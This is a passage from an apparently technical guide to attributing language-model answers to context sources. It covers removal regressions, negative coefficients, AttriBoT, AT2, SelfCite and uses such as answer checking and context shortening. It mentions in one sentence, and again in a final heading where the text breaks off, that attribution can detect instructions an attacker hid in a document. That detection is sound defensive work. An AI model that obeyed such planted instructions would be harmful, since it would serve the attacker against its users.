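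An experimenter who measured the raw score of "1932" instead of its probability would find that C has no effect. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) tested how much this choice matters on real prompts by ranking each prompt's tokens twice, first by their influence on the generated token's raw score and then by their influence on its log-probability. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. The test used gradients, which measure the response to tiny changes in the input, so the correlation may differ for removals.

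### Comparing two answers

The coefficient for "1932" alone doesn't reveal which answer gained from C. To find out, the experimenter can use the difference between two answers as the outcome of the regression:

h(v) = log p("1932" | v) − log p("1934" | v).

Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so h depends only on the raw scores of these two answers.

In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) argued for explaining why a language model produced one output instead of another. A model chooses each word from its whole vocabulary, and many distinctions affect that choice. Naming the alternative narrows the explanation to the distinction of interest. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) likewise divides the difference between two tokens' raw scores among the tokens of the input. Removal experiments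 can use the same difference as their outcome.

These are the least-squares coefficients for the bridge example over all 16 subsets, assuming that no source affects the score of "1935":

| Outcome of the regression | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit of "1932" | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| "1932" compared with "1934" | 2 | 2 | −2.91 | 0 |
| "1932" compared with "1935" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

C has a large negative coefficient when the rival is "1934" and none when it is "1935", so C supports "1934". If C instead stated only that the bridge did not open in 1932, it would lower the score of "1932" without favouring another year, and its coefficient would be about equally negative for every rival.

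These comparisons use the same removals, and the experimenter only has to also score the rival answer. When the two answers share their first tokens, as "193" + "2" and "193" + "4" do, the shared part cancels and a single run gives both probabilities.

The experimenter still has to choose the rivals. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a procedure for studying wrong answers. From the model's ten most probable tokens at the point where the answer goes wrong, it takes the highest-ranked one that would plausibly lead to a better answer. If none would, it tries the top ten from a stronger model in the same family, and if that also fails, a person chooses. For a source with a negative coefficient, the relevant rival is the answer that the source makes more probable, whether or not that answer is correct. Comparing the most probable answers with and without the source will usually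 reveal it.

### Contradictions, distractions and instructions

Several kinds of text could have the same negative coefficient as C:

- A report that the bridge opened in 1934 supports a rival answer.
- A correction stating that the 1932 date is wrong contradicts the answer without replacing it.
- An article about a different bridge, which opened in 1934, can lead the model to confuse the two.
- A note asking for full dates can lead the model to begin with "12 May 1932". The probability of the exact answer "1932" then falls, although the year is the same.

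Passages that distract a model are common in search results. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, studied passages that don't contain the answer to a question. They gave a model one such passage and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't answer the question. They then defined the passage's distracting effect as

1 − p("NO-RESPONSE" | question, passage).

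A distracting effect near 1 means the model would almost certainly try to answer anyway. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results had larger distracting effects than those further down. A second ranking step, which search systems add to improve results, made the top irrelevant passages even more distracting.

Amiraz and colleagues then placed these passages next to one that did contain the answer, using questions from the Natural Questions dataset and seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Adding a passage with a distracting effect below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, while adding one with an effect above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. With the more distracting passages, the accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

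These experiments measured accuracy and the probability of declining to answer, so they don't show how large the passages' coefficients would be. They do show that irrelevant text can lead a model to give another answer instead of the correct one. Text that contradicts the answer can do the same, as in Naphade's experiments with controversial questions.

One of Amiraz and colleagues' examples shows why a person should read a source before interpreting its negative coefficient. The question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and one passage supported the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. Another passage described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The second passage apparently made that answer more probable despite explicitly rejecting it.

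One passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Still, passages that were more distracting for one model tended to be more distracting for the others.

### Why the sign doesn't show what is true

C's coefficient would be −1.5 regardless of when the bridge opened. Suppose it opened in 1934, and A and B both copied a mistake from the same old guidebook. C would then be the only source with the correct date. C would be wrong if the bridge opened in 1932, and all three sources would be wrong if it opened in 1933. The model's probabilities would be the same in each case, and so would the coefficients, because the regression uses only those probabilities and the removal vectors. Neither contains independent information about the bridge.

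The coefficient also depends on the model. With the same evidence, C might influence another model less and have a coefficient of −0.3. By contrast, corroborative attribution, as Worledge and colleagues define it, doesn't depend on the model.

Knowing where an answer came from can still help predict errors. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on models' internal states to detect whether an answer came from the context or from memory. Error rates rose by up to 70% when a model relied on the wrong one, but relying on the right one didn't guarantee a correct answer. A negative coefficient is even weaker evidence of an error, because a false source also gets a negative coefficient when the model correctly rejects it.

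C's negative coefficient means that the answer would be more probable without C. If C gives a different date, a person can compare the sources or look for another record.

### Noise and side effects of deletion

Small negative coefficients often come from chance. With 94 irrelevant sources and a standard error of 0.25, about two would have coefficients of −0.5 or lower. The most negative coefficient in a long list is therefore likely to be well below zero, even if no source lowers the answer's probability.

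Published examples offer little guidance on which negative coefficients to take seriously. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show only the highest-scoring sources for each statement, four when the sources are sentences and eight when they are words. Liang and colleagues designed DeltaTrace to divide a change in log-probability into positive and negative shares for individual tokens, but one of their two deletion tests sets negative scores to zero. The other keeps the signs but hides the highest-scoring tokens first, so it mainly tests the positive scores.

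Deleting a source can also have a real and repeatable negative effect because it changes the meaning of the remaining text. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example of John and Charlie, deleting the sentence about Charlie turns "He sometimes visits San Francisco" into a statement about John. Suppose someone asks which city John visits, and the model misreads the full passage and answers "San Francisco". The deletion makes this answer more probable, so the sentence about Charlie gets a negative coefficient, although it doesn't mention San Francisco.

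Length can have a similar effect. If a long, irrelevant document separates the useful evidence from the question, deleting it brings them closer, which may help the model. The document's negative coefficient would then come from its length rather than its content. Liang and colleagues keep the distance fixed by replacing each hidden token with an end-of-text marker. If a source's negative effect disappears when filler of equal length replaces it, the source's length or position probably caused the effect.

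### A source whose effect changes sign

A coefficient is an average over subsets, and a source can lower the answer's probability in some of them and raise it in others. For example, suppose the question is where the designer of the bridge was born, and the target answer is "Leeds". Source E names the designer but also mentions a builder from York. Source F is a biography stating that the designer was born in Leeds. Let

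g = −2 + 2F + E(−2 + 3F).

| Sources present | g | Probability of "Leeds" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | 0.12 |
| E | −4 | 0.02 |
| F | 0 | 0.50 |
| E and F | 1 | 0.73 |

On its own, E lowers the logit by 2, because York is the only town the model reads about. When F is present, E raises the logit by 1, because it confirms that the person in the biography designed this bridge. With coin-flip removals, F is present half the time, so E's coefficient is (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5. Removing E from the full context lowers the probability of "Leeds" from 0.73 to 0.50, but a reader would conclude from the negative coefficient that E made "Leeds" less likely.

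If the experimenter keeps each source with probability p, E's coefficient is −2 + 3p. It is −1.7 when p is 0.1, zero when p is two thirds, and 0.7 when p is 0.9. The choice of p alone can therefore determine whether E appears to support the answer, have no effect, or lower its probability.

This matters when someone uses a negative value to decide what to remove. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) propose a way for platforms to pay the writers of documents that a language model summarizes. They tested it on Amazon product reviews, using 48 questions with eight reviews each. For each question, GPT-4o summarized every one of the 255 non-empty subsets of reviews, then graded each summary from 0 to 10 on how well it covered the relevant information. A review's payment depends on its Shapley value for that grade.

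They note that a document's value can be negative if it makes the summary worse, but they describe such values as rare and treat them as a sign that the search should not have retrieved the document. A platform could then remove the document and pay nothing for it on that question. This rule would wrongly remove source E, whose Shapley value is also −0.5 because the two sources interact only as a pair, even though removing E makes the result worse. The platform could avoid this mistake by checking the effect of the removal first.

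Negative values are probably rarer in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's setting than in removal experiments because their values measure how much a review contributes to a summary's grade for coverage, not how it changes the probability of a particular sentence. An additional review usually adds information or repeats what is already there, and neither should lower the grade. In their example about a wireless controller, the eight reviews have values from 0.17 to 1.83. If seven reviews praised the controller and one reported a fault, the critical review could improve the summary's coverage and receive a positive value. In a removal experiment, the same review could have a negative coefficient for the sentence "Buyers are happy with the quality" because it makes that sentence less probable.

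Small values in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's setting also contain noise. They attribute about 53% of the random variation to writing the summaries and 47% to grading them, and they average four grades per summary to reduce the grading noise.

### Negative interactions

Two sources can have a negative interaction even when neither has a negative coefficient. A and B have an interaction of −4 because they duplicate each other, but each has a coefficient of 2.

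Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used SPEX to explain a model's description of a picture as a dog playing with a basketball. Parts of the dog had negative interactions with one another, which Kang and colleagues interpret as redundancy, while the dog and the ball had a positive interaction.

In another of their examples, a negative interaction seems to reflect a real push away from an answer. They gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. In their version, the trolley is already moving away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model had to judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false. The correct answer is "true", but the model chose "false" 92.1% of the time.

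Kang and colleagues measured the logit of "true". Only two answers were possible, so a negative score means that a word made the model's usual wrong answer more likely. SHAP, which scores words individually, gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores and showed that the final sentence helped the model answer correctly. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley".

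They suggest that this combination is typical of the original puzzle and that the model may have learned the usual answer too rigidly. The sign of the interaction is consistent with this. If any one of the four words were enough to make "true" less probable, their four-way interaction would be positive, because −max(a, b, c, d) expands to a polynomial in which the product abcd has a plus sign. SPEX found a negative interaction, as would be expected if the logit fell only when all four words were present.

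This evidence comes from one puzzle and one model, and the individual words may not all have negative effects. Rewriting the puzzle would test the explanation more directly. If the model is recalling the original, replacing the trolley and lever with a lorry and a steering wheel should make "true" more probable, even though the reasoning required is the same.

### Checking a negative coefficient

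Before concluding that a source lowered the probability of an answer, the experimenter can make four checks:

1. Estimate the coefficient again with new random removals. With 32 runs and a standard error of 0.35, C's coefficient of −1.5 is more than four standard errors below zero. A coefficient of −0.4 would be only about one standard error below zero.
2. Remove the source from the full context. Without C, the logit of "1932" rises from 0.5 to 2, which agrees with the coefficient. Without E, the logit of "Leeds" falls from 1 to 0, which shows that E's negative coefficient doesn't describe its effect in the full context.
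3. Score the rival answers with and without the source. Removing C lowers the probability of "1934" from 0.31 to 0.02. If no rival date changes much, the experimenter can also score replies such as "The date is unknown" and other ways of writing the same answer.
4. Edit the claim in the source and keep the length the same. This tests whether the claim itself causes the effect.

If the second check finds no change, another source may contain the same claim, and the experimenter would have to remove both.

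For the fourth check, these are the results to expect in the full context if the date in C is what lowers "1932", and if the model finds 1936 as plausible as 1934:

| Date in C | Probability of "1932" | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1934, as in the original | 0.62 | "1934", at 0.31 |
| changed to 1936 | 0.62 | "1936", at 0.31 |
| replaced by neutral words of the same length | 0.88 | none |

If "1932" stays at 0.62 after the neutral edit, the cause must be something else in C, such as its topic, its length or another statement. The new date should be plausible, since Abbas and colleagues found that a model was more likely to keep its original answer when they moved a date by more than a century. The experimenter should also search the rest of C for indirect references to the old date. If C still describes the bridge as 88 years old in 2022, it will imply the old date even after the experimenter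 changes "1934" to "1936".

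## Lowering the cost

Leave-one-out scores take one run of the language model per source, and ContextCite's regression usually takes at least 32 runs per answer. The runs are independent, so a server with enough capacity can do them all at once and return the scores in almost the same time as a single run, though the total computation stays the same.

The number of runs is only a rough guide to that total, because some runs read more text than others. A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations to read one token. If there are d sources of T tokens each, every leave-one-out run reads d − 1 of them, and all the runs together take about

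2PT × d(d − 1) operations.

Removing one source at a time takes one run per source, and each run includes nearly the whole context, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sources. For 100 sentences, it equals 99 readings of the full context. If a coin flip decides whether each source is removed, each run includes about half the context, so 32 runs equal about 16 full readings.

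### AttriBoT's shortcuts

AttriBoT (Liu et al., 2024, revised 2025) approximates the leave-one-out scores of large models by combining several shortcuts, each of which also works on its own.

One of them reuses stored computation. In a model that reads from left to right, the internal state of each token depends only on the tokens before it, so deleting C from the bridge example leaves the states of A and B unchanged. The program can store these states during the run with the full context, then recompute only D, the question and the answer. Removing A, B, C and D one at a time means reprocessing 3, 2, 1 and 0 sources, a total of 6 instead of 12. The total is halved for any number of sources. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, with scores that differed only by rounding errors. The method saves little computation for ContextCite, which removes sources by coin flip, because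 the unchanged part before the first removed source is only about one source long.

AttriBoT can also score paragraphs before sentences. It removes each paragraph in turn, joins the highest-scoring ones into a shorter context, and removes single sentences from that. If each paragraph has H sentences and a fraction β of the paragraphs remain, the cost is

2PT × [(d/H)(d − H) + βd(βd − 1)].

If a context has 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs and two paragraphs are kept after the first stage, the model processes 10 × 90 = 900 sentences in the paragraph stage and 20 × 19 = 380 in the sentence stage. The total is 1,280 sentences, compared with 9,900 when each sentence is removed in turn from the full context. The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the two had a correlation of 0.97. The assumption fails when sources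 interact, as A and B would if they were sentences in the same paragraph.

The third shortcut uses a smaller model, called a proxy. The large model writes the answer, and the proxy only measures how probable that answer is after each removal. If the large model has P parameters and the proxy has P′, computation falls by a factor of P/P′. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the correlation for a 1-billion-parameter model was still 0.88. Proxies from a different model family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, were somewhat less accurate.

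To correct the proxy's errors, the large model can rescore a shortlist. If the shortlist contains a fraction α of the sources, the cost is

2T × [P′d(d − 1) + Pαd(αd − 1)].

Liu and colleagues kept the ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest, and these included 85% of the sentences that stood out for the large model.

The table applies the formulas to a 70-billion-parameter model and a context of 100 sentences in ten paragraphs. It excludes runs on the full context.

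| Method | Cost in full readings by the large model | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 99 | 1 |
| Stored computation | 49.5 | 2 |
| Paragraphs first, keeping two | 12.8 | 7.7 |
| 8-billion-parameter proxy | 11.3 | 8.75 |
| The same proxy, with the top ten rescored | 12.2 | 8.1 |
| Stored computation, paragraphs first and the proxy | 0.73 | 135 |

Rescoring the top ten takes little extra computation because the large model processes only short contexts. By combining the shortcuts, Liu and colleagues sped up attribution more than 300-fold. Attributing an answer then took about a thirtieth of the computing time needed to generate it.

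### How accurate AttriBoT is

Liu and colleagues tested whether AttriBoT finds the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores. They identified these with a statistical test for outliers, which takes the highest score and calculates

G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation.

If G is too large to be plausibly due to chance, the source counts as an outlier, and the test continues with the rest. All the sources were then ranked by their approximate scores, and the average precision was calculated. This measure is the share of outliers among the sources ranked at or above each outlier, averaged over all the outliers. If two outliers rank first and fourth, for example, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75.

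The AttriBoT experiments used about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and QASPER, which contains questions about scientific papers. AttriBoT matched ContextCite's precision with orders of magnitude less computation. The results were similar with Qwen 2.5 72B as the large model, although plain attention weights did unexpectedly well.

This comparison favours AttriBoT because it treats exact leave-one-out scores as the right answer. Suppose a context of 100 sources contains A, B and C, a source H that adds 1.5 to the logit on its own, and 96 irrelevant sources. A and B have leave-one-out scores of 0, so H is the only outlier, and a method that ranks H first has a precision of 1. Given enough runs, ContextCite would give A and B coefficients of 2 each and rank them above H. Its precision would then be 1/3, even though A and B together add 4 to the logit. The test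 therefore shows that AttriBoT obtains leave-one-out scores with little compute, but not that it explains answers better than ContextCite.

Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the context before using any leave-one-out method. Exact copies are easy to remove, but it is harder to catch two articles that give the same date in different words.

Shortening the context can also change the scores. If B's paragraph is removed and A's stays, A becomes the only source for 1932, and its score rises from 0 to 4. The new score is more informative, but it is not the leave-one-out score that AttriBoT is meant to approximate. Both the paragraph stage and the shortlist keep only the highest scores, so they would drop C, the source that lowers the answer's probability.

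One test of AttriBoT used the sentences that people marked as evidence in HotpotQA as the standard, instead of leave-one-out scores. AttriBoT was 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out scoring, and its precision was only 10% lower.

### Estimating removals by fading sources out

AttriBoT's shortcuts usually work, but their accuracy isn't guaranteed. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues introduced a method with a provable error bound that holds under an assumption about the model.

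Their method fades sources out instead of deleting them. Each source has a weight wᵢ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully removed), and its tokens count 1 − wᵢ times as much as usual in every attention calculation. A Taylor series around the full context then describes the answer's log-probability, φ:

φ(w) = φ(0) + Σ aᵢwᵢ + Σ Tᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + terms of higher degree.

Removing only source i means setting wᵢ to 1 and all other weights to 0, which gives φ(0) + aᵢ + Tᵢᵢ plus higher-order terms. Backpropagation, which computes gradients during training, finds all the aᵢ at once with the computation of a few runs. The Tᵢᵢ are harder to find because they are the diagonal of a table with d² entries.

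Random numbers make it possible to estimate the diagonal without computing the whole table. In a simplified version, the program draws a random sign xⱼ, either +1 or −1, for each source. A single round of differentiation gives the sum of Tᵢⱼxⱼ over all j, for every source i. Multiplying that sum by xᵢ gives

Tᵢᵢ + Σ Tᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the sum now covers only the other sources. The products xᵢxⱼ average to zero over many draws, so the average approaches Tᵢᵢ. Liaw and colleagues call the result of each draw a sketch. They use complex random numbers instead of signs, so that each draw also helps to estimate the higher terms.

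In the bridge example, suppose that fading a source out changes the logit according to

0.5 − 4w_A w_B + 1.5w_C.

This agrees with the original formula whenever every weight is 0 or 1. The gradient immediately gives the effect of removing C, a rise of 1.5. For A, each sketch gives −2 or +2 with equal probability, and these average to 0, the correct leave-one-out score. The variation comes from the interaction between A and B, which would show that they are duplicates, but the method averages it away as noise.

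The sources with the strongest interactions have the noisiest estimates. If the total size of the table's entries is limited, only a few sources can be very noisy. The method identifies these sources from the sketches, then removes them one at a time to measure their scores exactly.

### What the theorem guarantees

The higher terms also have to shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues assume a property called stability: for every positive number B and every degree r,

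‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ.

Here ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of degree r, and α(B) is a number that depends on the model, the context and the answer. The theorem uses B = 4, so the limit falls by a factor of four each time r increases by one.

If stability holds, they prove that every estimated score is within ε × α(4) of the true one, with a fixed probability such as 99%. The number of model evaluations needed is at most a constant times

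√log(1/ε) / ε.

This number doesn't depend on how many sources there are. An earlier method for training data, adapted to contexts, would need roughly log(d)/ε² evaluations.

They also prove a matching lower bound, which means no method using the same kind of evaluations can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof uses functions with only second-degree terms, so the leave-one-out scores are the diagonal entries of T. Each evaluation gives only the product of T with two chosen vectors. If T is random and there are too few evaluations, at least half of the diagonal entries remain partly unpredictable. The bound doesn't apply to methods that use the model's internal structure in other ways.

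However, the constants are large. For ε = 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, the settings in the proof require about 19,500 evaluations, and each sketch takes longer than an ordinary run. Removing the sources one at a time takes less computation unless there are more than 19,500 of them, which is realistic only if every token is a source. The guarantee can also be loose. In the bridge example, α(4) is about 45, so ε = 1/16 allows an error of 2.8 in the logit, almost twice the size of C's score.

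The theorem doesn't show that real language models are stable, and the evidence so far comes from one prompt. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve invented news items and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only one item contained the answer. They directly measured the effect of removing that item, then kept it in the context and used sketches for the other eleven. The estimated size of the terms fell from the first degree to the fourth, as stability requires. Over 128 trials with eight sketches each, the estimates also varied less than those of the earlier method.

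The experiment therefore tested stability only with the most important source held in place, and could not test terms above the fourth degree. Liaw and colleagues call their experiments "extremely minimal" and note that, with twelve items, removing each one directly may be faster.

### AT2: learning which attention heads to trust

A method can also avoid new removals altogether by learning from removals in other contexts. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, published by Cohen-Wang and colleagues in April 2025, does this with AT2 (Attribution with Attention). AT2 fits one regression over many examples and reuses it, while ContextCite fits a new regression for every answer.

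A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Some heads attend to the facts that the model is about to use, and others attend to text that seems unrelated. AT2 learns a weight θₕ for each head h, and the score of source i is

score(i) = Σ θₕ × attentionₕ(i),

where the sum covers every head in every layer. To get attentionₕ(i), the program adds up the attention that head h pays to the source's tokens and averages the total over the answer's tokens.

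Two invented heads show why the weights matter in the bridge example:

| Source | Attention from head 1 | Attention from head 2 | Plain average | Score with weights 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |

The plain average ranks the irrelevant source D first, and the weighted version ranks it last. C still has a positive score although it lowers the probability of "1932". AT2 allows negative weights, so it could correct this if some other head attended mainly to conflicting evidence.

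The training procedure has three steps:

1. Collect 2,000 examples, each with a context, a question and the model's answer.
2. For each example, remove random sets of tokens 32 times by blocking attention to them, and record the logits of the sentences in the answer.
3. Start with equal weights for all heads. Over 1,000 training steps, adjust them so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as strongly as possible with the actual logits.

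Step 2 takes 64,000 runs, after which AT2 needs no more removals. ContextCite would use the same number of runs on 2,000 answers with 32 removals each, or on 250 answers with 256 removals each. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 computed the scores for a new answer in less than half the time of a single model run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using summaries of news articles and three sets of questions. AT2 performed as well as separate regressions that used many removals, even when they trained it on a general collection of instructions instead of examples from the same task. The weights, trained with single tokens as sources, also worked when the sources were sentences.

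They ran a similar test on reasoning text, which some models write before their final answer. The sources were sentences or tokens from the reasoning and from any context provided. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, AT2 again matched regressions that used many removals. These scores measure only direct effects, so a source that influenced the answer through the reasoning may get a very low score.

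AT2 requires access to the model's attention weights and must be trained separately for each new model. Because it learns from removals decided by coin flip, it estimates average effects and can't show that A and B are duplicates.

AT2's scores have no fixed units. Training rewards correlation within each example, which stays the same if every score doubles, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that the source adds 2 to the logit. For the same reason, low scores for every source don't reliably show that the model answered from memory. A ContextCite user can hold out some removals to check the regression for a particular answer, but an AT2 user has to make new removals for that check.

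### SelfCite: removals as a training reward

AT2 produces scores for an answer that already exists. Removal effects can also train a model to cite its sources as it writes, as Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, showed. For each statement, their reward for a citation is

log p(statement | only the cited sentences) − log p(statement | everything except the cited sentences).

The reward is high if the cited sentences are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the context is not. These are the rewards for some possible citations in the bridge example:

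| Cited | Log-probability with only the cited sources | Log-probability without them | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.13 | −0.47 | 0.35 |
| A and B | −0.13 | −3.53 | 3.40 |
| A, B and D | −0.13 | −3.53 | 3.40 |
| C | −3.53 | −0.13 | −3.40 |
| D | −2.13 | −0.47 | −1.65 |

A alone is enough to make "1932" probable, so the reward distinguishes A from D, which leave-one-out scores can't do. But adding the irrelevant source D to a citation of A and B doesn't lower the reward. Chuang and colleagues therefore limited most citations to 384 tokens when choosing among candidates.

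They started with LongCite-8B, which others had already trained to cite sentences. The model generated ten candidate citations for each statement, and they kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model on 2,000 questions to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. The selected citations tended to be longer, so they padded the original ones with random nearby sentences where necessary to keep the model from simply learning to cite more. Without this padding, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and the citation score on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5.

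Across five sets of tasks, training raised the average citation score from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten citations from the trained model raised it to 79.1. ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 removals and 68.9 with 256, but it used a model that had not been trained to cite. GPT-4o graded the citations by whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so the scores don't measure whether those sentences caused the model to write it.

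The reward also provides little information when the model already knows a fact, because the statement stays probable with or without the cited sentences. Trinh and colleagues raise this problem for SelfCite and for removal methods in general. They trained three models on documents that supplied half of the passages in each test context, then compared the source rankings before and after training. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the model and the attribution method, where 1 means identical rankings. The scores from ContextCite and AttriBoT also tended to fall. Other effects of the training may explain some of the change.

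### Choosing a method by cost

The table compares the costs for a context of 100 sentences. The AttriBoT figure is for a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter proxy.

| Method | Cost before the first answer | Cost per answer, in full readings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out, with stored computation | none | 50 |
| AttriBoT, all three shortcuts | none | about 1 |
| ContextCite, 32 removals | none | 16 |
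| ContextCite, 256 removals | none | 128 |
| AT2 | 64,000 runs | less than 0.5 |
| SelfCite, after training | training on 2,000 questions | only the writing of the citations |

Methods that search for interactions cost far more, since even ProxySPEX can need thousands of runs per answer.

An approximation may be unnecessary for short contexts. With stored computation, exact leave-one-out scores for 33 sources take about as much compute as 32 random removals, and fewer sources take less. ContextCite may still be the better choice if duplicates are likely.

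For long contexts, an experimenter can use a method that needs little compute, such as AT2, to decide which sources to remove. If AT2 ranks A and B highest, the experimenter can do the four runs that measure a pair's interaction to find out whether either source can replace the other.

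## Uses: checking answers, shortening contexts and finding planted instructions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite in 2024 and used its scores for three tasks: checking whether an answer is correct, cutting a long context down to the parts that matter, and finding instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Later work tested other methods on the same tasks, some of which need far less computation.

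### Checking an answer against its top sources

A model can check its own answer by reading the context again, but it may misread a long context the second time too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore showed the model only the sources that had most influenced the answer:

1. The model answers a question from the full context.
2. ContextCite scores every sentence, using 256 removals, and the program keeps the k highest-scoring ones.
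3. The model merges the question and answer into a statement, such as "The bridge opened in 1932".
4. The model reads only the kept sources and answers yes or no to whether they justify the statement. The probability of "yes" is the verification score.

They tested this on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. For HotpotQA, they kept the whole document if it contained a top sentence. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher verification score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On both datasets, the AUC was substantially higher with the top sources than with the full context.

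Less text can make an answer easier to check. In the earlier example, the model answers "1928", the year that work on the bridge began, instead of the year it opened. The document that led to this error has the highest score for "1928". Given only that document, the model is more likely to detect the error. If the answer has no basis in the context, the top sources will probably be irrelevant, which should make "yes" unlikely.

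But keeping only the highest-scoring sources hides evidence against the answer. In the bridge example, the check with k = 2 uses A and B, which both give 1932, and leaves out C. Adding the source with the most negative coefficient to the check would correct this without any more removals.

Another check uses less compute and needs neither the regression nor a second reading. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scored each sentence of an answer with the full context and with none, then took the average difference in log-probability per token. A small difference suggests that the context doesn't support the sentence. The table gives the AUC for detecting unsupported sentences, using a 14-billion-parameter model to score them. RAGTruth contains a mix of summaries, descriptions of data and answers to questions. TofuEval contains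 meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short factual answers.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between full and no context | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Highest ContextCite score | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| A language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

On the first two benchmarks, two runs per answer did about as well as ContextCite, so the regression is hard to justify just to check whether a sentence has any support. Even with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap reached 0.717 on RAGTruth, using about 1/47 of the judge's computation. The judge was more accurate on all three benchmarks, as one would expect, since it compares the sentence with the text directly.

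Removing passages is still useful for showing a reader where to look. Bouke split each context into five passages and found the one whose removal most lowered a sentence's probability. Three people examined 120 supported sentences and judged that this passage fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%. The models that computed these probabilities had not written the answers, so the results don't show what caused the original model to write each sentence.

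### Shortening the context

The highest-scoring sources can also replace the context. In a second experiment, on the same model and datasets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer from the full context, then answer again from only the highest-scoring sources. They kept the top 2 to 16 sources for HotpotQA and the top 8 to 128 for Natural Questions. The average F1 score for word overlap went up on both datasets.

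Shortening the context to the top sources can improve answers even though those sources led to the original answer, including when it was wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. In one, the model finds the right source but misinterprets it because other text distracts it, and removing that text can help. In the other, the model relies on the wrong source, and shortening the context keeps that source and may discard the right one. The improvement suggests that distraction causes some of the mistakes.

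In the bridge example, keeping only A and B raises the probability of "1932" from 0.62 to 0.88. This helps if the bridge opened in 1932. If it opened in 1934, the procedure has removed the only correct source and made the wrong answer more likely.

AT2, which computes scores from learned attention weights, needs much less computation to shorten a context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, with whole passages as sources. The model answered better from contexts shortened with AT2 than from the full context, or from contexts shortened with average attention or a regression on 32 removals. The researchers had trained this version of AT2 on HotpotQA, which may have improved its results. The model also did substantially better when it received only the two passages needed for the answer, so the other passages were making its answers worse.

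Another approach scores sources by their effect on the correct answer instead of the model's own answer. Deng, Shen and colleagues (*Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2025) define a passage's value as the fall in answer quality when only that passage is removed. They keep every passage with a positive value, so they don't have to choose k. This also addresses the second kind of mistake, because a passage that misleads the model gets a negative value.

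The rule has the same weakness as leave-one-out scores. If 1932 is correct, the values of A, B and D are zero and C's is negative, so the rule would keep nothing and the probability of "1932" would fall to 0.12. Deng and colleagues therefore first remove passages that duplicate another's meaning. With B removed, A has a positive value and is the only source the rule keeps, so the probability is 0.88.

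Nobody knows the correct answer in advance when a system is in use, so Deng and colleagues trained a small model to predict the values. This was difficult because about 80% of the passages in the training data had values near zero. Across eight tasks and two language models, their method improved results by an average of 15.03% over the leading alternatives.

All of these methods compete with tools that shorten the context before the model answers. *Provence* (2025) describes a trained model that removes irrelevant text while it ranks the search results. It adds almost no computation and causes little or no loss in answer quality. Attribution requires generating a first answer and then running the model again with sources removed, so it has to offer a greater benefit to justify the extra computation.

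### Finding planted instructions

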